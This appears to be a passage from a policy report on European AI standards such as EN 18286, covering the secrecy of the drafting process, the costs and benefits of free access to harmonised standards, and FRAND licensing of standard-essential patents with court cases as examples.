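JTC 21 keeps its papers on an online platform owned by CEN and ISO. Several Commission officials have logins, so they can read papers that the Commission does not count as its own. The right of access covers only documents that an institution holds, so an institution can follow a committee's work closely and still have very little to release.

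The Commission could hold more drafts than it does, because by its own account EU law obliges the standards bodies to send it any draft it asks for. A member of the public could then request that draft, but the Commission has said it would refuse the request to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

The two sides give conflicting accounts of who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on the same closed platform, so outsiders can't see how many experts replied, or whether a consultant paid by a technology company counted as independent. The committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each person.

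The complainant suggested that the committee follow the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to reject the rule on conflicts, but members could still disclose their employers without being excluded. On publishing names and papers, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing the names, at least, should have almost no effect, because people don't buy standards to find out who was on the committee.

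The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the reasons for its 25 November finding of no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed each standard meaningfully before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho still made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

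The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, and the decision didn't settle whether the public has a legal right to the drafts. In her letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman had called the issues significant because of the standards' legal status and their possible impact on fundamental rights. She seems to have concluded, roughly, that the Commission behaved properly under the current rules but that those rules allow too much secrecy.

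### When should access begin?

An outsider's access to EN 18286 has gone up and down as the standard moved towards legal effect.

| Stage | What an outsider could read |
| --- | --- |
| Working drafts | Nothing, under the committee's confidentiality rules |
| Public enquiry, while still a draft | The enquiry draft, through national standards bodies |
| On sale, from July 2026 | The final text, for a price |
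| Cited in the Official Journal, from October 2026 | The final text, free on request under the Commission's own reading of the law |

The Commission's choice of citation as the starting point is easy to apply and principled, because nobody gains or loses a legal right from the text until it is cited. If the text were free earlier and the Commission then refused to cite it, CEN and CENELEC would have given away an ordinary commercial document. Early drafts can also mislead. A small company that read a working draft might spend months preparing for a test that the committee later dropped.

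The public also has some influence before citation, through the enquiry. CEN reported in 2025 that all of its national members give drafts to people who ask, and that 31 of them (91%) have websites for commenting. Groups that represent the public also have seats, so they can object to a weak clause long before the public sees it. The trade unions' confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, the European consumer association has experts in every working group, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286.

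But EU law sometimes requires openness even for documents that have no legal effect. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court ruled that the European Parliament was wrong to withhold tables showing the compromises under discussion in negotiations on a new law, although the tables bound nobody. The judges thought that citizens should be able to follow the negotiations in time to influence them. CEN and CENELEC can answer that the EU treaties require special openness from legislators, whereas a standards committee only fills in the detail of an existing law. That distinction is sound for standards on bolts and crushed stone, but less convincing when the detail includes how much bias a recruitment system may show.

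The worst gap in access is between the enquiry and the citation. Suppose the enquiry draft of a standard requires providers to test for bias every year, and a trade union supports it. After the enquiry, the committee changes "every year" to "at appropriate intervals". While the Commission decides whether to cite the standard, the union could point out that the new wording lets a provider test once a decade, but it has to buy the final text to notice the change. If it waits for the free copy, the presumption of conformity will already be in force, and the union will have to persuade the European Parliament or a national government to lodge a formal objection.

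Starting free access when the standards bodies send the finished text to the Commission would close that gap. The bodies would lose little on a standard that is later cited, since the text will become free anyway. They would face a real loss if the Commission declined to cite a standard, because the free access could not be undone. The EU could compensate the owner in those cases, which should be few if Commission officials have reviewed the drafts throughout.

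The arguments for and against opening working drafts and minutes are more evenly balanced. Experts from competing companies may find it easier to compromise in private, and an engineer may defend a bad position for longer if she knows her employer's customers will read the minutes. But secrecy also protects a company that wants to remove an expensive test without anyone knowing who asked.

JTC 21 could deal with much of this by publishing the comments it received on each draft and its replies, naming the organisation behind each comment but not the individual. Companies could still bargain in the meetings, but the public would be able to see their written requests.

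## How free access affects standards bodies' income and the use of standards

The European rulings require free access to some standards, but it is unclear how much money the standards bodies will lose. The bodies warn that the loss could cripple them, while campaigners expect free texts to reach far more people. Most of the income figures are old estimates from the organisations that sell the standards, and there is even less evidence about readership. Judging by these figures, though, AI standards seem to account for a tiny part of the income at risk.

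### How much income comes from sales

Sales bring in about 70% of ASTM's revenue, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes* (2026). ASTM sells a subscription to more than 2,300 construction standards that building codes refer to, so part of that income depends on governments adopting its work.

ISO's central office gets its income mainly from its national members' subscriptions and from sales of standards, including royalties on copies the members sell. Lower sales in one country therefore reduce ISO's income as well as the national body's.

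In Europe the national bodies sell the standards and set the prices, so the same text can cost more in one country than in another. Kanevskaia reports that harmonised standards bring in only about 4.6% of CEN's financing and thinks their importance may be largely overstated. This is a fair point about CEN's central organisation, but, as she also notes, the national bodies would lose the sales.

National standards bodies differ widely in how much they depend on selling standards. *Free Access to Harmonised Standards*, by the consultant Harmes-Liedtke, reports that BSI, the British body, earns most of its revenue from training and certification, while some smaller bodies in Central and Eastern Europe depend very heavily on sales. Free access might therefore be an inconvenience for BSI but cause a crisis at some of these smaller bodies.

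The best-known Europe-wide estimates come from a 2011 impact assessment by the European Commission, as quoted by BusinessEurope (2024), a federation of European business associations. The Commission put sales of standards in Europe at more than 230 million euros a year. It estimated that making harmonised standards free would cost national standards bodies 50–100 million euros, or up to 10–20% of their operating budgets.

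Those figures imply combined budgets of about 500 million euros, which would make sales a little under half of the total. That average is rough, and the assessment is 15 years old. The assessment also assumed that the bodies could no longer sell harmonised standards, and did not estimate the loss if people could read them online for free but still had to pay for a copy.

The Commission has since reviewed the system again without producing a better figure. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports significant problems in collecting data on costs and benefits. It concludes that standards bodies have a strong incentive to work on harmonised standards, whatever their business model, because these standards carry so much legal value. If that is right, most bodies would want to keep writing them after access became free, but they would still need money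 to pay their staff.

### What is at stake if only harmonised standards are free

CEN and CENELEC have nearly 27,000 documents in their portfolios. The European Commission (2025) counted more than 3,600 harmonised standards, equal to about 13% of that number. Some of these belong to ETSI, which already provides its standards for free, so the harmonised share of CEN and CENELEC's documents is a little lower.

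Harmonised standards probably sell better than the rest. Staff at national standards bodies, interviewed for a 2021 study that BusinessEurope quotes, estimated that the third of standards cited in legislation brought in more than half of sales. On that estimate, a cited standard earns about 2.3 times as much as an uncited one. The interviewees worked for the sellers, and the cited third includes standards that aren't harmonised. But the estimate is plausible, since a company that needs a standard to comply with the law has good reason to buy it.

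As a rough calculation from these figures, if harmonised standards earn as much as the average cited standard, they would make up 13% of the documents and bring in about 22% of sales, or 51 million euros a year. That is close to the bottom of the Commission's range. The figure would be about 71 million euros with the higher estimate of 5,000 harmonised standards that Zhou and colleagues used.

Both results assume that every sale disappears. If people could read the standards online but had to pay to print or download them, many companies would go on buying them. If a third of sales disappeared, the loss would be about 17 million euros a year, close to the 18 million that the EU has spent annually on standardisation since 2014, according to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*. The EU would have to nearly double its spending to cover that loss, and nearly quadruple it to replace all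 51 million.

The sums for AI are far smaller. On the same estimates, the average cited standard brings in about 14,000 euros a year across Europe. That equals a little over 100 copies at 125 euros, the midpoint of the 50 to 200 euros that Harmes-Liedtke gives as a typical price. Ten AI standards selling at that rate would bring in 140,000 euros a year. They might earn much more, because so many companies now use AI, but even 20 times the average would be 2.8 million euros.

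In 2025 the EU and EFTA, a group of four neighbouring countries, committed about 8.3 million euros in grants to CEN and CENELEC, according to CEN's annual report to the Commission. Replacing the income from AI standards would therefore be affordable even if the standards sold exceptionally well, so lost income is a weak reason for charging people to read EN 18286. Defenders of sales could rightly reply that nobody is proposing to open the AI standards alone, and that a principle that applies to standards for recruitment software also applies to standards for cement. Lost income is then an argument about the whole European system.

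### Sales do not pay for the writing

BusinessEurope also quotes an estimate that a European standard cost between 780,000 and one million euros to develop in 2020. Sales of 14,000 euros a year would take more than 50 years to cover that. Companies bear most of the cost by paying the experts. The 2021 study counted more than 155,000 of them and valued their work at 2.5 billion euros, or about 16,000 euros each.

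BusinessEurope uses these costs to show what free access puts at risk. In May 2024 the Commission had 62 pending requests for access, covering around 10,000 European and international standards, and BusinessEurope valued the investment in those standards at roughly ten billion euros. But the income at risk is what the standards bodies earn from selling the documents, which is a small fraction of that sum. The companies that paid for most of the work do not receive this income, and they still benefit from a common standard if other people can read it for free.

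BusinessEurope has a better argument about who benefits. The 2021 study found the largest productivity gains in industries that buy from the sectors applying the standards. These industries benefit from a standard without paying to write it, and many never need to buy a copy. If the benefits spread that widely, it is reasonable to fund at least part of the system through taxes.

Compensation would have to vary by country. A 2010 estimate put the sum needed at between 180,000 and six million euros, depending on the national body, so equal payments would give some bodies too much and others too little. BusinessEurope (2026) wants the revised standardisation law to create a legal basis for compensation. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, reported in May 2025 that the Commission had read the 2024 judgment as requiring free access without compensation. The cigarette ruling of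 April 2026 makes that position harder to defend.

### What happened to sales when free copies appeared

The two ASTM cases should have produced good evidence on lost sales, because in both, someone had put the plaintiff's standards online for free. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for years by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2023. The judges noted that ASTM's sales had risen over that period and that the plaintiffs had no economic analysis showing harm.

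ASTM's sales rose, but they might have risen more without the free copies. Engineers also might not have trusted scans on a campaigner's website. The result shows that standards bodies can survive this kind of copying, but an official website that offered every current standard in a convenient form could affect sales differently.

In the *UpCodes* case, sales of individual PDF copies of the standards fell significantly after ASTM updated them, so UpCodes could argue that the old editions had lost most of their market before it posted them. ASTM's strongest figure was that sales provide 70% of its revenue, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted that nobody had said how much of this came from standards that governments had adopted.

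The size of the loss depends heavily on that missing figure. If adopted standards brought in a quarter of ASTM's sales and free copies cut that income by half, ASTM would lose about 9% of its revenue, which an organisation can plan for. If they brought in three-quarters of sales and all of that income disappeared, ASTM would lose more than half of its revenue and might not survive.

The court also lacked clear evidence of which editions the construction subscription included. Some evidence indicated that it contained the latest editions, while other evidence suggested that certain subscribers could also read old ones. If most subscribers pay for current editions, a website that posts old ones is a weak substitute for the subscription.

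Timing is another weakness. The trial judge ruled only about six months after UpCodes began posting the standards, so a customer with an annual subscription might not yet have had to decide whether to renew. ASTM could now compare the change in sales of the ten standards after UpCodes posted them with the change in sales of similar standards that UpCodes had not posted. That would be better evidence of the effect on sales than a list of subscribers who had visited the UpCodes website.

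Free reading might even increase sales. In a comment under Harmes-Liedtke's article, Nelson Assal writes that Brazil has offered free previews of standards since 2012. Readers can view each standard only twice, with a time limit based on its number of pages, and cannot print or download it. Assal says that sales increased, but gives no figures. Even if he is right, these previews are restricted, and unlimited access to the full text could reduce sales.

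### Who pays when the text is free

ETSI can afford to give its standards away because its members pay high fees. Kanevskaia warns that if CEN and CENELEC copied this model, higher fees might discourage non-commercial groups, which are already underrepresented. Some already cannot afford to take part. CEN reports that Bulgaria's best-known consumer organisation declined the national standards body's invitation to join in 2025 because it lacked the money.

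The fee need not be high if enough people pay it. Spreading the 51 million euros over 155,000 experts would cost each about 330 euros a year, or 2% of the value of the work they already contribute. A company that lends an engineer to a committee would hardly notice the fee, but a union or charity might, so the bodies could charge only commercial members. They should also keep votes independent of the size of the fee, or large AI developers would in effect be buying influence over the standards.

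ETSI's model has political drawbacks too. The EU amended its standardisation law in 2022 partly to improve how ETSI is governed. In 2024, BusinessEurope complained that the Commission was increasingly passing over ETSI when requesting new standards. The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC rather than to ETSI, the European standards body that already publishes for free.

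The IETF has no membership fee, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. It pays its staff with money from the Internet Society, a non-profit, and from meeting fees and sponsorship. Participation is cheap, but people whose employers give them time to read hundreds of messages and travel to meetings can still have more influence than people who volunteer in the evenings.

Congress funds NIST, so NIST does not need buyers or sponsors for its AI framework. Harmes-Liedtke raises the familiar objection that governments which pay for standards may demand more say over their content.

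IEEE sells some of its standards, while sponsors of its GET programme pay to make others free, including some on AI ethics. A sponsor can gain from this without influencing a standard's wording. For example, if IEEE had a strict standard and a lenient one on related subjects, a developer could pay to make only the lenient one free, and small firms would be more likely to use it.

A standards body can also charge for certificates instead of documents. GlobalG.A.P., a private scheme for farm produce, publishes its standards for free and collects fees from certifiers and certified producers. BSI issues more than 84,000 certificates a year, so a charge of 100 euros on each would raise at least 8.4 million euros annually. Those who want to advertise their compliance would then fund standards that anyone could read for free.

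Charging for certification would work well for ISO/IEC 42001, since companies already pay auditors to certify them. It would work less well for the AI Act, because many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess themselves. Harmes-Liedtke points out that a charge on certification raises nothing from a company that does not need an outside certifier. A standards body that depends on income from certification also has a reason to make certificates easy to get.

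Governments can instead buy the right to publish standards. Kanevskaia says that France and the Netherlands have done this for national standards their laws refer to. For ten AI standards, such a payment looks like the simplest answer. It keeps membership cheap, gives no company a sponsor's influence, and is small enough for the EU to agree on several years in advance.

### Free access to a standard that never arrives

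A dispute over money can reduce the number of standards people can use. Harmes-Liedtke wrote in March 2026 that, since ISO and IEC went to court, the Official Journal had added to its list only standards with no international counterpart. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications* also reports that copyright restrictions had kept standards from reaching the Commission.

Medical devices are at high risk of having no standards to cite, because most of their standards share text with ISO standards. A manufacturer that follows an uncited standard gets no presumption of conformity, and a right to read cited standards doesn't help patients if there are none.

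EN 18286 avoided this problem because JTC 21 wrote it specifically for the AI Act. A later AI standard that reproduces an ISO test method may face it. If it does, the Commission would have to reach a licensing agreement with ISO, ask JTC 21 to write its own method, or adopt common specifications. Writing a new method could easily cost more than a licence, and would leave companies with two tests to run.

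BusinessEurope also says that the court rulings have made industry less willing to help write standards. It is harder to believe that free access itself has had this effect, because employers get no share of the sales and would save money if they no longer had to buy copies. They may have better reasons to be frustrated, such as the legal checks the Commission added after earlier rulings, which have made the process slower and more burdensome, according to its own evaluation.

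### Does the price keep small firms away?

Small Business Standards' *SBS reply to the Call for Evidence* (2025) argues that a primary aim of the new European law should be to make standardisation accessible to small firms and start-ups. Small firms would clearly prefer free standards, but it is much harder to find out how many go without a standard because of its price.

*Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (Bianchini and Gori, 2025), the study behind the Commission's 2025 evaluation, drew on desk research, a public consultation, targeted surveys, interviews and a workshop. These methods are good for finding out what people who deal with standards complain about, but they tend to miss people such as a founder who saw the price of a standard and gave up on standards altogether. They also cannot show how many more people would read a standard if it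 were free.

The Commission's summary puts more weight on a different obstacle, saying that small firms and civil society groups often lack the resources, capacity and skills to take part effectively in writing standards. Free access to EN 18286 would not give a start-up the staff for committee work, but it could help a little, since people are unlikely to volunteer to improve a standard they have never read.

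The 2021 study found that companies use harmonised standards mainly to comply with EU law. A provider that needs a standard for compliance will probably pay 150 euros for it, but people with no product to sell are more likely to go without. Sales figures don't include those people, which is one reason standards bodies may underestimate the demand for free access.

BSI's Micro Subscription, which lets customers view its entire catalogue online, is one of the few discounts with a published number of users. According to CEN's report, it has just over 400 subscribers, in a country with millions of small businesses. The low uptake could support the case for selling standards by suggesting that price was never the main barrier, but it could also mean that many firms haven't heard of the offer, which BSI plans to make easier to find.

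Requests for free access in Europe have also been modest. By March 2025, a year after the court's judgment on the toy standards, the Commission had received around 350 requests covering about 500 eligible standards, according to the Council of the EU. That is roughly one in seven harmonised standards. Filing a request takes more effort than clicking a free link, so more people would use a link, though any estimate of how many more would be a guess.

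The numbers of subscribers and requests are poor measures of public benefit, because a consumer group that can alert thousands of people counts as one reader.

### Why NIST and ISO cannot settle the question

If far more companies used NIST's free AI framework than the paid ISO/IEC 42001, price might not be the reason. The two seem well suited to testing how price affects use, because they cover similar ground and the NIST framework came out less than a year before the ISO/IEC standard.

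The users of a standard are hard to count. Anyone can download the NIST framework without registering, and a company can follow it without telling anybody. Certifiers can count the organisations that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not those that bought the standard and applied only parts of it. A survey could ask companies whether they use each document, but a firm that copied four headings into a policy would count the same as one that had passed a full audit.

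Companies also have different reasons to use each document. Texas gives them a legal reason to follow NIST's generative AI profile. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful when a bank or hospital wants proof that an outsider has checked its supplier, and NIST's framework does not provide that proof. A company that wants the certificate has to pay for an audit and months of staff time, so the price of the standard itself probably has little effect on its decision.

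Suppose a survey found that 60% of American AI companies used the NIST framework and 20% used ISO/IEC 42001. The gap might come from the price of the ISO standard, but it could equally come from NIST's reputation in the United States, or from the fact that its framework was published earlier and requires no audit. The reverse result would not show that price doesn't deter companies, since customers might be insisting on ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

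A better test would compare the same text at different prices. Kanevskaia notes that prices vary between countries, so researchers could compare sales across countries if the national bodies released their sales figures. They could also count how many copies of harmonised standards people obtained in Slovenia before and after those standards became free there in January 2025, and compare the change with that for standards still on sale. If requests for the free standards rose fivefold and sales of the others did not change, price would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would still have to find out who the new readers were, because ten extra copies for one manufacturer matter less than first copies for ten small firms.

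### A ten-person company's bill

The prices above are enough to estimate what a small provider would pay. Suppose a ten-person company sells CV-sorting software and wants to follow EN 18286. Suppose also that the standard has three normative references, each costing between 50 and 200 euros, like EN 18286 itself. Later the company decides to follow ten AI Act standards, which together require 20 other documents.

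Three employees need the texts. The last column assumes the company buys a separate copy for each of them at full price.

| What the company buys | Documents | One copy of each | Three copies of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 alone | 1 | €50–200 | €150–600 |
| EN 18286 and its references | 4 | €200–800 | €600–2,400 |
| Ten AI standards and their references | 30 | €1,500–6,000 | €4,500–18,000 |

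Suppose that complying with the Act takes one employee a full year, at a cost of 80,000 euros, and that the company spends another 20,000 euros on legal advice and testing. Buying one copy of EN 18286 and the standards it references would add less than 1% to that 100,000 euros, which no sensible company would consider reason enough to abandon a product.

One copy of each document in the full set would add between 1.5% and 6%, and three copies of each could add as much as 18%. A multi-user licence might cost less than three separate copies, but the company would also have to pay again for new editions. The number of documents and the licence terms therefore matter much more to this company than the price of any one standard.

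The founders may also have to spend several thousand euros on standards before they have any customers, to find out whether the product is worth building. If the standards were free to read, they could check first and buy copies only if they went ahead.

A large developer might pay the same 18,000 euros, or several times as much for a bigger team, out of a compliance budget of millions. A rejected applicant can get EN 18286 from the Commission for free, but the three documents it references could still cost her 150 to 600 euros. She has no product to sell and can't be sure the documents would help her case.

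## Patents on what a standard requires, and FRAND licensing

Free access could save the ten-person company in the last example up to 18,000 euros. But the company might still owe far more to a firm that holds a patent on a method the standards require, even if the company developed that method independently.

A patent is standard-essential if a product cannot meet the standard without using the patented method. Competitors can usually design around other patents. If one firm patents a way of compressing log files, another can compress them differently. Because a standard-essential patent leaves no such alternative, its owner can demand payment from everyone who complies with the standard, and can ask a court to ban the products of anyone who refuses. If the law also makes the standard compulsory, a company that will not pay has to leave the market.

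### How a cheap invention becomes expensive

Suppose the committee writing clause 7 of the hypothetical Agent Shutdown Standard can choose between three equally good ways to send a stop signal. No inventor can charge much, because the committee could pick another method. Once the committee has chosen and a start-up has spent $200,000 building that method into its agents, the inventor could ask the start-up for $150,000. The start-up would probably pay, although the invention is no better than the two the committee rejected.

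The US District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013), described hold-up as a patent owner's ability to demand more than its technology is worth and capture the value of the standard itself. The threat grows as more companies adopt the standard and spend money they cannot get back.

Hold-out is the reverse: a company uses the invention, drags out the negotiations and bets that the owner will settle for too little because suing is slow and expensive. This could easily happen to a small laboratory that had patented a safety test if a large AI developer with hundreds of lawyers used the test.

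Royalty stacking happens when many patent owners each charge for the same standard. Suppose a start-up sells an AI image generator for $60 a year, of which $6 is profit. A standard for marking AI images uses patents from 12 owners, and each asks for 1.5% of the price. The start-up can afford one fee of 90 cents, but all 12 fees add up to $10.80. It would lose $4.80 per customer. If the owners agreed to share 3% of the price instead, the start-up would pay $1.80 and keep $4.20.

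### What owners promise

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, share a patent policy meant to prevent hold-up. A patent owner states on a form whether it will offer free licences, offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse to do either. If it refuses, the policy text published by ITU bars the standard from including anything that depends on the patent. CEN and CENELEC endorse the policy in their *Guidelines for Implementation of the Common Policy on Patents*, so it also matters for the AI standards that JTC 21 is writing.

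The middle option is the FRAND promise, which American courts usually call RAND. It commits the owner to license everyone, but the standards bodies leave the owner and the user to negotiate the price. Neither ITU nor IEEE had defined "reasonable" when the court ruled in the *Microsoft* case in 2013, although IEEE added a definition of a reasonable rate to its rules in 2015. Most standards bodies forbid members to discuss licence terms while they write a standard, for fear that competitors who discuss prices will break competition law. So a committee normally chooses a patented method without knowing what the licence will cost.

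An expert witness in the *Microsoft* case testified that engineers who write standards typically do not know whether the technology they are considering is patented. Patent owners can also declare too many patents, because standards bodies do not check the declarations. This leaves courts to decide which patents are valid, whether the standard needs them and what a fair price would be.

### What Motorola asked for and what it got

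In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to its essential patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a video compression standard. It wanted 2.25% of the price of each finished product for each set of patents. Microsoft sued, arguing that the offers broke Motorola's promises to IEEE and ITU. The court held that the promises were contracts that Microsoft could enforce, although it was not a party to them.

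The judge heard 18 witnesses and set rates for Microsoft's Xbox game console.

| Patents | Motorola's request | Rate the judge set | Range the judge thought reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wi-Fi | 2.25% of the price | 3.471 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |
| H.264 video | 2.25% of the price | 0.555 cents | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |

Figures from Motorola's expert imply an average Xbox price of about $260, so a 2.25% royalty would have been roughly $5.85 per console. That is about 170 times what the judge allowed for Wi-Fi.

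Stacking was one of the judge's main reasons. At least 92 organisations owned essential Wi-Fi patents. Motorola's expert had reduced its Wi-Fi request to between 1.15% and 1.73% of the console's price, to allow for patents that Microsoft would license in return. If 92 organisations had each requested even the lower figure, the royalties for Wi-Fi alone would have come to 106% of the console's price.

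To find a fair rate, the judge imagined the two companies negotiating with the FRAND promise in mind. They would have asked how much Motorola's patents contributed to each standard, and how much the standard and the patents mattered to Microsoft's products. The judge then looked for real licences to compare, but rejected several that Motorola offered because they had settled lawsuits, covered many other patents or included patents that had since expired.

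For video, the best comparison was a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together for one fee. Motorola's share of the H.264 pool's income would have been 0.185 cents per product. Pool members can also use each other's patents, so the judge added twice that amount for the value of membership, for a total of 0.555 cents. The judge based the doubling on a blog post by a Microsoft executive, who wrote that the company paid about twice as much into the pool as it got back. The judge had no better evidence, but a blog post is a poor basis for a rate that applies to millions of products.

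Motorola's history shows how hold-up works. In 2003, before H.264 was in wide use, Motorola's negotiator objected that a proposed fee of 20 cents to $1.50 per unit for the whole patent pool was too high for mobile devices. Seven years later Motorola wanted 2.25% of the price of a laptop for its patents alone, or $22.50 on a $1,000 machine.

A jury later found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.5 million. SWIPLit's *Ninth Circuit Upholds First District Court Determination of FRAND Licensing Rate* (2015) reports that an appeals court upheld the award in July 2015. The case took almost five years, and the top of the judge's range for video was still about 30 times the bottom. A start-up could not have afforded the case, and the promise would have given it little idea of what it was likely to pay.

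### The steps before a ban

A ban threatens a company more than a fee does, since the company may have to stop selling its product while the argument continues. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited when owners can ask for one in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), a dispute over 4G phone patents. It held that an owner with a dominant market position that has made a FRAND promise can break competition law by seeking a ban too soon. The negotiation should go as follows:

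1. The owner tells the company which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The company says that it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific offer in writing, including the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The company replies in good faith and without delay. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer and the company is already using the patent, the company provides security, such as a bank guarantee, that also covers past use.

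The owner's steps make hold-up harder, and the company's steps make hold-out harder. The company may still dispute whether the patent is valid or essential while it negotiates, and both sides can agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. The rules do not stop an owner from suing for money straight away.

The process is fair in principle but would be hard for a small AI company to follow. The 4G standard involved more than 4,700 essential patents, and the CJEU accepted that a company might not know it was using one. The court also noted that patent owners often keep their existing licences private, so only the owner can easily check whether an offer is non-discriminatory. A ten-person firm would have to write a fair counter-offer without knowing what its competitors pay. If owners had to publish their licences, or at least the rates in them, the firm could prepare its counter-offer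 much more cheaply.

### A British court sets a worldwide price

Patents are national, so a company that sells worldwide could in theory face a separate lawsuit in every country. British courts have avoided this by setting the terms of a global licence. In *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that courts may do so even if one side objects, and may ban a company that refuses the licence from using a British patent.

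Unwired had bought phone patents from Ericsson and made its money by licensing them. It sued Huawei over five British patents. The courts found two valid and essential and two invalid. Huawei argued that a British court had no right to price foreign patents that nobody had tested. The UK Supreme Court replied that companies normally license whole portfolios without testing every patent, and that a licence could provide for lower royalties if Huawei later defeated important foreign patents.

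Huawei also complained that Samsung had a better deal. The judges held that non-discrimination requires a patent owner to offer everyone the same price list, but not to give every customer the best terms it has given anyone. A small AI developer could therefore insist on the list price and still pay more than a large competitor that had negotiated a discount.

The *Unwired* decision relied on the patent policy of ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, so it does not automatically cover a standard from ISO or JTC 21. But the reasoning could easily apply to those standards too, because patent owners who make the FRAND promise on ITU's form also offer licences worldwide. An AI company might then have to accept a global licence to keep selling in Britain.

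The judges saw no risk that owners would use the threat of a ban to charge exorbitant fees, because an owner can get a ban only after offering terms that a court considers FRAND. This safeguard depends on courts being able to determine what FRAND terms are, and a later case over Apple's iPhones suggests that they struggle to do so.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Optis, an American patent owner, sued Apple in London in 2019 over patents it said were essential to 4G. The High Court set the price of a licence at $56.43 million in 2023, and the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million in May 2025. Linklaters calculates in *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) that the higher award implied a price of about $40 per device for all 4G patents combined.

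The Supreme Court overturned that award on 2 December 2026. *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the court found the Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on a licence between Optis and Google, given the patent owner the top of the range of fair rates, and ignored the usual six-year time limit for lawsuits. The judges also set aside the High Court's lower figure (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*). The High Court now has to start again, more than seven years after Optis sued.

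Results in the American side of the dispute have varied just as much. ip fray's *Apple’s Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026) describes an award of $506 million to Optis, then one of $300 million after a retrial, and then a win for Apple.

The decision may still help companies that use standards. If a patent owner is not entitled to the top of the range, it has less reason to reject a fair offer and risk a trial. The time limit also protects a company that adopts a standard in good faith and is later billed for 12 years of past use.

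Another British ruling makes patent pools easier to challenge. In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Tesla go ahead with a claim that the rates for Avanci's pool of 5G patents were not FRAND. Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* explains that companies can bring such claims even if the pool's operator never made a FRAND promise to a standards body. Tesla still has to prove its claim. But if AI companies set up a pool for, say, watermarking patents, its operator could not avoid the FRAND promise by arguing that only the pool's members had made it.

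A Munich court has issued guidance that gives companies a clear route to challenge licence offers, but lawyers expect it to widen the differences between European courts, according to Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework*. Patent owners can then choose the court that suits them best, so a company selling AI across Europe has to prepare for the least favourable one.

### The EU's abandoned regulation

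In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation meant to settle more of this before anyone went to court. Owners would list their essential patents in a public register at the EU's intellectual property office, and independent experts would check samples to see whether the patents were really essential. The office would also help estimate the total royalty for a standard, and an owner would normally have to try up to nine months of conciliation before suing.

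Companies that mainly use standards, such as carmakers, tended to support the plan. Large patent owners such as Nokia and Ericsson opposed it, arguing that it would delay lawsuits and so encourage hold-out. The European Parliament backed an amended version in February 2024, but a year later the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The owners had a point about delay, but nine months is short compared with the *Optis* case. The public register would have been particularly useful for AI, because a regulator could have looked up who claimed patents on a standard before relying on it. Without the register, a regulator can start with ISO's online list of patent declarations, though the list doesn't show whether those declarations are correct.

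### Standards without royalties

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, avoids most arguments about price by requiring free licences. Under its *Patent Policy* (2017), W3C will not approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent that is not available royalty-free. Companies accept this as a condition of joining a working group.

A participant can still exclude a patent from the free licence by naming it during a set period while the group is drafting. The group then learns of the patent early enough to design around it. A participant that stays silent commits to a free licence. Individual experts invited by W3C only have to license patents they control, so an academic does not have to make commitments about a university's patents.

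W3C's policy, like FRAND policies, cannot bind a company that never joined the group. An outsider can wait until the standard is popular and then demand money, without having promised even FRAND terms.

A royalty demand can hold back a standard that protects people, as W3C found with P3P, a format that would let web browsers read a site's privacy policy automatically. While W3C was developing P3P, a company asked for a royalty on its technology. Weitzner, speaking for W3C in Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards*, said this "discouraged a lot of people from putting effort into the work". P3P is a closer parallel to AI safety standards than phone standards are. Phone makers will pay a great deal for 4G because customers demand it, but few companies were eager to tell users more about their privacy policies, so even a modest fee gave them a reason to stop.

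Free licences also matter to volunteers, because even a "reasonable" fee can shut out free software. The H.264 patent pool charges nothing for the first 100,000 copies and then 20 cents for each copy up to five million. On those terms, the author of a free safety tool would owe $180,000 on a million copies without having earned anything from them.

The main argument against compulsory free licences is that inventors may keep their inventions out of standards. The Washington judge worried that if royalties were too low, owners of valuable patents would do this and develop proprietary systems instead. But according to the same judgment, the Norwegian company Telenor contributed many of the core ideas in H.264 and chose not to patent them. Companies that contribute to a standard can gain from it without royalties, because they already know the technology and can sell products that use it. This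 applies to a large AI developer but not to a small laboratory that sells only its invention.

### Which AI safety standards patents could reach

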